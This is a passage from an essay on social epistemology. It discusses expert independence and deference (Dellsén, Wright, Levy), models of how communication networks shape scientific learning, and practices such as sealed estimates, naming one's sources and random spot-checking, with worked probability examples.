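5. When the more dependent group is unanimous, the claim is therefore less likely to be true.

Dellsén could not simply have used Condorcet's theorem, which concerns what happens as a group gets bigger, not as its members become more independent.

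Jack Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but objects to the second step. Dellsén meant it only to ensure that neither group was more expert than the other. Wright argues that it would be just as fair to assume that the groups are equally likely to agree when the claim is false. That assumption reverses the result, making agreement in the more dependent group the better evidence. We can't infer from how often experts agree whether they agree on truths unless we also know something about how they reason.

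Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two experts each accept it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

| | Both accept it if it is true | Both accept it if it is false | Chance that it is true if both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| More dependent, on Dellsén's assumption | 64% | 14% | 82% |
| More dependent, on the opposite assumption | 74% | 4% | 95% |
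| Second expert copies the first half the time | 72% | 12% | 86% |

The pairs in the second and third rows both score 1.56 on Dellsén's measure of dependence, compared with 1.36 for the pair with unrelated errors. Yet compared with that pair, agreement is much weaker evidence in the second row and slightly stronger evidence in the third. Experts might resemble the pair in the third row if they tend to overlook the same truths but seldom believe the same falsehoods.

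Dellsén replied to Wright that he meant to compare only groups that have already agreed. The proof still fails, because the last column of the table covers only those cases and the result there can go either way. Dellsén's paper also offers a weaker assumption in place of step 2, but Wright finds much the same fault with it. Combined with step 1, it restates the conclusion.

Dellsén still seems to be right that deference among experts weakens their joint testimony. In the last row, copying raises the pair's chance of agreeing on a true claim only from 64% to 72%, but triples their chance of agreeing on a false one, from 4% to 12%. This results from how copying works, not from dependence as such. His measure counts even the pair with unrelated errors as somewhat dependent, because good experts often agree simply by being right.

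Wright's own reason for valuing independence is what he calls critical triangulation. A group that examines a claim from more critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake. If Iris accepts a claim on Jill's word, nobody uses what Iris knows, and she might have noticed an objection that Jill could not. This works only if the two know different things, because ten identical experts working separately are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

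A committee therefore needs members with varied skills as well as members who say what they think. Norway and Sweden often advise on new laws through expert committees, whose reports usually present a consensus. Wright points out that members can feel pressure to go along with the rest. The committee then loses the objections of any member who gives in, and if all its members trained in the same place under the same people, they may have few different objections to begin with.

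Wright argues, more modestly than Dellsén, that deferential groups will more often agree on something false. This does not by itself make their agreement worse evidence, because they may also agree on truths more often. He thinks their agreement is worse evidence if extra viewpoints prevent false agreement more than they prevent agreement in general, as we should expect if the experts are competent. He also allows that other effects may sometimes work in the opposite direction. For example, Iris and Jill might rule out several rival explanations by talking, when neither could have done it alone. Their verdicts would then be closely linked and more reliable, although neither had deferred.

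### Levy's case against autonomy

Levy thinks the ideal of intellectual autonomy is misleading. He imagines a planet just like ours, except that its philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". They say a virtuous person shouts people down only at the right time and in the right way, and should often listen respectfully. They agree with us about every case, but Levy thinks the name would still make them too tolerant of heckling. He argues that "intellectual autonomy" is almost as bad a name, because its defenders always have to add that it includes relying on other people.

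Levy would replace it with "intellectual interdependence", a term from the philosopher Heather Battaly. It means thinking with other people, which includes judging whom to trust and contributing what one knows. His best argument is that people need others even to know when to hold back. A layperson should have no firm opinion about whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, but she can know that she shouldn't only because experts have told her that nobody knows. Someone surrounded by liars is no better off alone, since she might avoid some falsehoods but would have no way to replace them with truths.

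Some defenders of autonomy say that a person can rely on a tradition and still govern herself if she understands its ideas deeply enough to make them her own. Levy answers that hardly anyone understands more than a narrow subject that well. Most people think they can explain far more than they can. And someone who has mastered a subject no longer depends on others for it, so the proposal is no guide to depending on them well.

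Levy also blames the ideal for some of the trouble with "do your own research". He says even the slogan's critics seldom ask whether laypeople should be doing such research at all, though he admits he knows of no systematic study of how critics respond. Even if he is right about them, this would be weak evidence that a philosophers' term has harmed public debate.

Levy concedes that people who see themselves as thinking with others might be too easily cowed and keep quiet about information that conflicts with the group's conclusion. He replies that dissent mostly helps when institutions channel it, as journals do when they get criticism from anonymous reviewers, and that this is itself a way of thinking with others. This answers admirers of the lone genius well. But a reviewer is of little use to an editor if she writes what she expects the other reviewers to say, so Levy's institutions also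 need people who report their own impressions. His objections are therefore much stronger against self-reliance as an ideal of character than against Dellsén's duty, which people owe to one another.

### Who has the duty, and when it lapses

According to Dellsén, the duty to think for oneself falls on people whom others consult as experts, and only on the subjects they are consulted about. A particle physicist owes a cosmic-ray theorist his own judgement about particles, but not about vaccines. The same reasoning seems to apply to some laypeople, because the harm comes from letting others count a copied verdict as a separate one. A juror who simply follows the foreman misleads everyone who assumes that each of the twelve jurors made their own judgement. Dellsén also remarks that everybody is an expert on their own life. If a doctor asks a parent whether her feverish child is drowsier than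 usual, the parent should describe what she has seen, even if a nurse has just said that the child looks fine.

The duty weakens as more people do the work. For the experts in the table, one acceptance makes the claim 80% likely, a second independent one raises this to 94%, and a third to more than 98%. A fourth expert of the same kind can add little, though one who would make different mistakes may still be useful. The duty can also give way in an emergency, when quick agreement matters more than slightly more reliable agreement. It never covers everything an expert does, so if the second doctor has to treat the patient herself, she should act on all she knows, including her colleague's diagnosis. An expert who has no time to study a question can avoid misleading anyone by saying whose judgement she is relying on.

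Most laypeople have no duty to think for themselves on most subjects. Nobody counts Carl's opinion as evidence about the climate, and Matheson thinks that research like Carl's is unlikely to improve what society knows. Dellsén's answer even requires some laypeople to defer, because a reliable consensus is of no use to them if they don't. Carl can still read about the climate because he wants to understand it, as long as he doesn't abandon the scientists' conclusion when he can't follow the statistics.

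Sometimes a person should not check a claim at all. If Matheson's partner says the dogs have been fed and he refuses to believe it until he sees the evidence, he treats his partner as dishonest or incompetent for no reason. Matheson thinks this wrongs the speaker, and that it is worse when the doubt comes from prejudice, as when someone dismisses a credible colleague's report of harassment. Asking for reasons doesn't wrong the speaker if the hearer already believes the claim and wants to understand it. Nor does asking for a second opinion before a serious operation, because the patient can believe her first doctor and still want to be surer.

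## How a group can keep both trust and checking

Dellsén's doctor follows a rule of reporting her own reading of the tests even though she believes her colleague's diagnosis, and this helps other people more than it helps her. The difference between what is good for one inquirer and what is good for a group can be much larger. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) proved in *The Independence Thesis* that some ways of learning succeed for a person working alone but fail when everyone in a group uses them, and that the reverse is true of others.

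### One doctor and many doctors

In their model, each member of a group repeatedly chooses between options, such as treatments for a disease, whose chances of success are fixed but unknown. Members see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. A method counts as successful if the chance of choosing a best option approaches 100% as the rounds go on.

Suppose a doctor working alone picks a treatment at random with probability 1/*n* in round *n*, and otherwise uses the one with the best record so far. Her random trials become rarer but never stop, so a good treatment that had bad luck early on always gets another chance. Now suppose she experiments less when she has colleagues to learn from, using the probability 1/*n*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of doctors whose results she sees, including herself. With two colleagues, *k* is 3, and after the first round she can expect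 to make only about 0.2 more random trials in total (1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 and so on). If all three doctors follow this rule, there is a slightly better than even chance that none of them makes another random trial after the first round. Experimenting less seems sensible to each doctor because she has more evidence, but the group can easily settle on a worse treatment for good as a result.

In the opposite case, each doctor has a favourite treatment, which she tries with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise she uses whatever has the best record. A doctor working alone can get stuck, because if her favourite does fairly well at first, she never tries anything else. But in a group where every treatment is somebody's favourite, someone keeps trying the best one. Her colleagues see the results and switch to it, then their colleagues do, until the whole group uses it. The group succeeds because its members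 are slightly biased in different directions and still follow the evidence most of the time.

These results cover only the very long run, so we can't use them to work out how many patients would get the wrong treatment first. The doctors also share their results honestly and never pass on rumours. Individual and group success can sometimes go together, since Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved that a group succeeds if every member uses a method that would succeed in any group, however bad the other members' methods were.

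In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) are sceptical of explanations that attribute a real group's success to its members' irrationality. They argue that information cascades are better understood as a problem of cooperation. For example, a water-filter buyer who followed her own tip against the crowd would be helping later buyers.

### Why less communication can help

In the doctors' model, a group can fail because everyone stops experimenting too soon. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), had already found that sharing results widely can cause this. In his example, four medical researchers know the success rate of an old treatment but not whether a new one is better. The new one is better, but they put the chances of this at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she expects to be better, so only the last two test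 the new one.

1. Both tests happen to go slightly badly. Each result was 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds in its favour by two thirds.
2. All four researchers hear both results, and their confidence falls to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%.
3. Nobody now expects the new treatment to be better, so nobody tests it.
4. Work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong.

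This happens 16% of the time when the new treatment is better. If the most confident researcher had heard only about her own test, she would still have been 56% confident and would have tested the treatment again. The researchers abandon the better treatment because they all hear about the same two unlucky results at once, even though nobody reasons badly or copies anyone.

Zollman then simulated larger groups with a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher starts with a random opinion, tests the treatment she prefers and updates on the results she can see. He compared a ring, where each person sees only the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. The ring was more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. In a rerun of the model with ten researchers, the complete network settled on the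 better treatment about 89% of the time and the ring about 97%.

He also tried every possible way of connecting six researchers. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were complete or nearly so. When the new treatment did worse than expected, about four times as many people changed treatments in the complete network as in the most reliable one. It made little difference whether some people had many more links than others. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, a very influential person could lead a group astray, but participants were revising guesses and could not gather new evidence.

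### How narrow the effect is

Zollman thought the networks would rank the same whatever numbers he put into the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappeared. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

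The reason is that very similar treatments are hard to tell apart. If the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients will have fewer than 500 successes and so count against it. If it works 52.5% of the time, only about 5% will. Misleading results are then so rare that restricting communication does little to protect people and mainly slows them down.

The ring's advantage in accuracy grows with smaller batches, because small samples mislead more often, and shrinks with bigger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. If each round lasted a month, the ring would take about 165 years and the complete network less than two.

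Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better in this model, but they describe other models in which it does. In one, people regularly try the option they think is worse, so the group does not need isolation to keep experimenting. In another, some members are biased and only want to win the others over, and people who see more results are harder to mislead. In a later review, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

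It would also be odd to hide evidence from people when they have too little of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some people keep testing an unpromising option, or agreeing how much data the group needs before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Under such an agreement, Zollman's four researchers could have shared both bad results and gone on testing. All these models support the finding that a group needs a period in which its members try different things. Poor communication is just one way to get that, and it deprives members of useful evidence.

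### Contact at intervals

A group may be able to combine contact with independent work. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, had people in groups of three each search for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, with 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve it. Members of some groups saw one another's latest routes after every round, others only after every third round, and others never.

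| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes the group tried | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Average quality of all routes | Good | About as good | Worse |

People in constant contact copied good routes quickly but stopped looking for better ones. People without contact explored more, but those with poor routes had nobody to learn from. Groups with intermittent contact avoided both problems. They were better at finding the shortest route than groups in constant contact, a difference that was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences in ability and between maps. Their advantage over people without contact was not significant, so the evidence that they combined the benefits of copying and exploring is stronger than the evidence that they were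 better at finding the shortest route than people working alone.

Even the person with the best route in a group improved most after a round of contact that followed time apart. A route that is longer overall can still improve on the best one along some stretch, and people had more such stretches to share after working separately.

In a second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click. With this option, they explored much less, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route about 39% of the time. Breaks from other people helped only when participants used the time to try something new.

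The task suits this way of working because everyone could see at once how long a route was, and people could borrow part of someone else's solution. Bernstein and colleagues do not expect the same benefit on simple problems that need little exploration, or on very irregular ones where a small change to a good solution can ruin it. The groups also had only three members, and nobody had a reason to mislead the others. The experiment gives a committee drafting a plan a fair reason to alternate between meetings and separate work, but it doesn't show how long members should work separately.

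### Reporting two opinions

People who work separately keep their different opinions for a while, but they lose those differences if everyone who hears the others blends all the opinions into one. Suppose a homeowner asks three builders what it will cost to repair her roof. Based on their own inspections, they would say $8,000, $4,000 and $4,000, which average about $5,300.

1. The first builder says $8,000.
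2. The second hears this, takes the average of that and his own figure, and says $6,000.
3. The third hears both, averages them with her own $4,000, and also says $6,000.
4. The homeowner averages what she has heard and gets about $6,700.

Each builder reasonably took the others' opinions into account, but the homeowner counted the first builder's opinion three times, once directly and twice through the other two. His opinion makes up two thirds of her average, while the third builder's inspection makes up only a ninth. If the three are equally good and make unrelated errors, her average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent builders' estimates. The last two reports also agree exactly, which makes $6,000 look better supported than it is.

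The builders can prevent this by giving both figures. The third builder would say, "My own inspection suggests $4,000, but having heard the others, I would expect $6,000." The $4,000 is her own impression, and the $6,000 is her all-things-considered belief. The homeowner can average the builders' own impressions, and the third builder can still use her better-informed figure if she has to order the materials herself.

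According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, this distinction seems to go back to a comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Nelson complained that there was no accepted name for the opinions people hold before they take everyone else's into account. Hal Finney, who devised the example of the two coins, then wrote a post about it. The idea attracted little attention until about 2017, when several writers, including Lewis, took it up or arrived at it independently. The distinction answers a worry about the modesty he defends, because someone who gives her own conclusion only one vote can still work on the question and tell others what she found.

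The water-filter buyers could have prevented their cascade in the same way, by buying the popular brand but mentioning what their own friends had recommended.

But the two opinions can be hard to separate. The EA Forum quotes an early commenter who asked whether something a person picked up long ago is her impression or her belief. A builder who trained under the first one may have learned his habit of overestimating, and her honest impression will then repeat his error. Hearing the $8,000 figure before she climbs the ladder may also affect what she notices. A listener may forget which figure was which, or act on an impression that the speaker would not have acted on herself.

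### Judging before conferring

If people write down their own view before hearing anyone else's, they don't have to reconstruct later what they would have thought on their own. The homeowner, for example, could ask for three sealed estimates.

The order of speaking matters most when somebody important goes first. In the example of Condorcet's theorem, nine voters were each right 70% of the time, and their majority was right about 90% of the time. Suppose one of them is the chair and announces her view first, without pressing anyone to agree, and each of the other eight has an even chance of adopting it instead of using his own judgement. The majority is then right only 73% of the time, hardly better than the chair alone.

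Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which sharing ideas early in a brainstorming session reduced both the number and the quality of the ideas.

Members still need to talk after giving their first answers. In Finney's example, each person has seen one coin, and they could never learn from their first votes alone that both are heads. When different people hold different pieces of the evidence, a vote without discussion wastes most of it. Committing to an answer may make people slower to change it, since they tend to give extra weight to an answer they think of as their own. Collecting the first answers anonymously could help, because nobody then has to defend one in public.

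Sealed votes also cannot remove errors that came from a common source, such as a misleading summary the chair circulated the week before. The chair would do better to give members the original documents, or to ask some of them to start from different ones.

### Saying when you are deferring

On most questions, people rely on someone else and have no impression of their own to report. They can still say whom they are relying on. Otherwise, a listener may count one opinion several times. If five colleagues who are each right 80% of the time endorse a claim that had seemed as likely to be true as false, the odds in its favour are 1,024 to 1 if they judged it separately, but only 4 to 1 if four of them are repeating the fifth.

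Naming the source also lets corrections reach the people who need them. If a colleague says that a drug causes bleeding without naming the study he read, a listener who knows of a mistake in that study won't know that it affects his claim. If he names the study, she can tell him about the mistake, and he can tell the people who heard the claim from him.

People sometimes have to go along with a decision they think is wrong in order to work together. This is a different kind of deference, and it causes trouble when others mistake it for agreement. In Kant's example, an officer obeys an order but may publish his criticism later. An employee can likewise carry out a plan and tell her manager that she would have chosen another, so that the manager gets both her cooperation and her warning.

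Whether people defer openly depends on how others respond. If a group expects its members to defend every opinion with arguments, someone who admits she is relying on a colleague looks lazy or ignorant, so she will probably invent arguments or keep quiet. A better response is to treat "I haven't looked into this, but I trust her on it" as a respectable answer and take the objections to the colleague. Even in a group that accepts this answer, people forget where they learned most things. "Experts say" is also too vague to help, because it could mean one person or a thousand who checked.

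If a group's members are open about when they are deferring to others, the group may discover that nobody has checked the claim. That is useful to know, but somebody still has to check it.

### Random spot-checks

A large group can check nearly all the claims it relies on even if each member checks only a few. Suppose 500 people rely on the same 1,000 claims, and each independently picks ten at random to check, or 1% of them. The chance that nobody checks a particular claim is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so on average more than 99% of the claims are checked at least once.

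A look does not always succeed. If each one has an even chance of catching an error, a given person has a 0.5% chance of both checking a particular false claim and seeing what is wrong with it. All 500 will miss it with probability 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the group catches about 92% of the errors. More generally, if *n* people each check a share *s* of the claims and a look succeeds with probability *h*, the share of errors they catch is

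1 − (1 − *sh*)ⁿ

Someone who checked all 1,000 claims herself would do a hundred times as much work and catch only half the errors. She would do better to check ten and trust the others to report what they find in the rest.

The 92% depends on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

| What people do | Errors the group corrects |
|---|---|
| Everyone checks a random 1% and reports every error found | 92% |
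| Half the people skip their checks | 71% |
| People report only one in five of the errors they find | 39% |
| Everyone picks from the same, most popular tenth of the claims | 10% |
| Half the errors are obvious to any checker and half are invisible to all | 50% |

The system works fairly well even when some people don't bother to check claims. This matters because checking mostly benefits others, as in Rogers's paradox, so people are tempted to skip it. It does more damage when people notice an error and don't report it, which may happen if reporting it would offend a friend or a superior, or if they have nobody to report it to.

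Letting members check whatever interests them is even worse, because they check the claims everybody talks about 50 times each and the dull ones not at all. Choosing claims at random prevents this, and it also keeps a dishonest member from predicting which of his claims will go unchecked.

The shared blind spot is the hardest problem to notice. In the last row of the table, a check still finds an error half the time on average, as in the first row. But everyone catches and misses the same errors, so ten times as many checkers would still find only half. Such a group would probably be very confident, because so many people had checked. It needs checkers with different training or methods, for the same reason Wright wants variety among experts.

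False alarms are another problem. Suppose ten of the 1,000 claims are false, and each checker wrongly rejects 2% of the true claims they look at. The group will flag about nine of the ten false claims, but also about 94 true ones. If it dropped every flagged claim, it would lose about ten truths for each error it removed. Somebody competent should therefore examine the flagged claims more carefully, which means looking at about 100 claims instead of 1,000. Members can also keep to checks within their abilities, such as whether a quotation is accurate or a sum adds up.

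If someone can organise the checks, a rota works better than random checking. For the same total work, it can have exactly five people check each claim, and the group then catches 97% of the errors if people miss errors independently of each other. The organiser can also see who has not reported back. Random checking suits groups that have no organiser or don't want to reveal who will check what.

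One person can use spot-checks to decide how far to trust a source. If she checks 20 randomly chosen claims from a website and spots each false one half the time, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one error if a fifth of the site's claims are false, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred is. She learns much less if she checks only the claims she already doubted.

In the earlier example of the misprinted syrup labels, 5,000 households bought from each batch. If every parent compared one label in a thousand with a dosing table, and each check had a 50% chance of catching a misprint, the parents would have the same 92% chance of catching the error in a bad batch. They would then have to tell the pharmacist, who would have to warn the other households. But with checks this rare, there is an even chance that about 1,400 households would open their bottles before anyone noticed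 the error. When the first dose can do serious harm, somebody has to check the labels before the bottles are sold.
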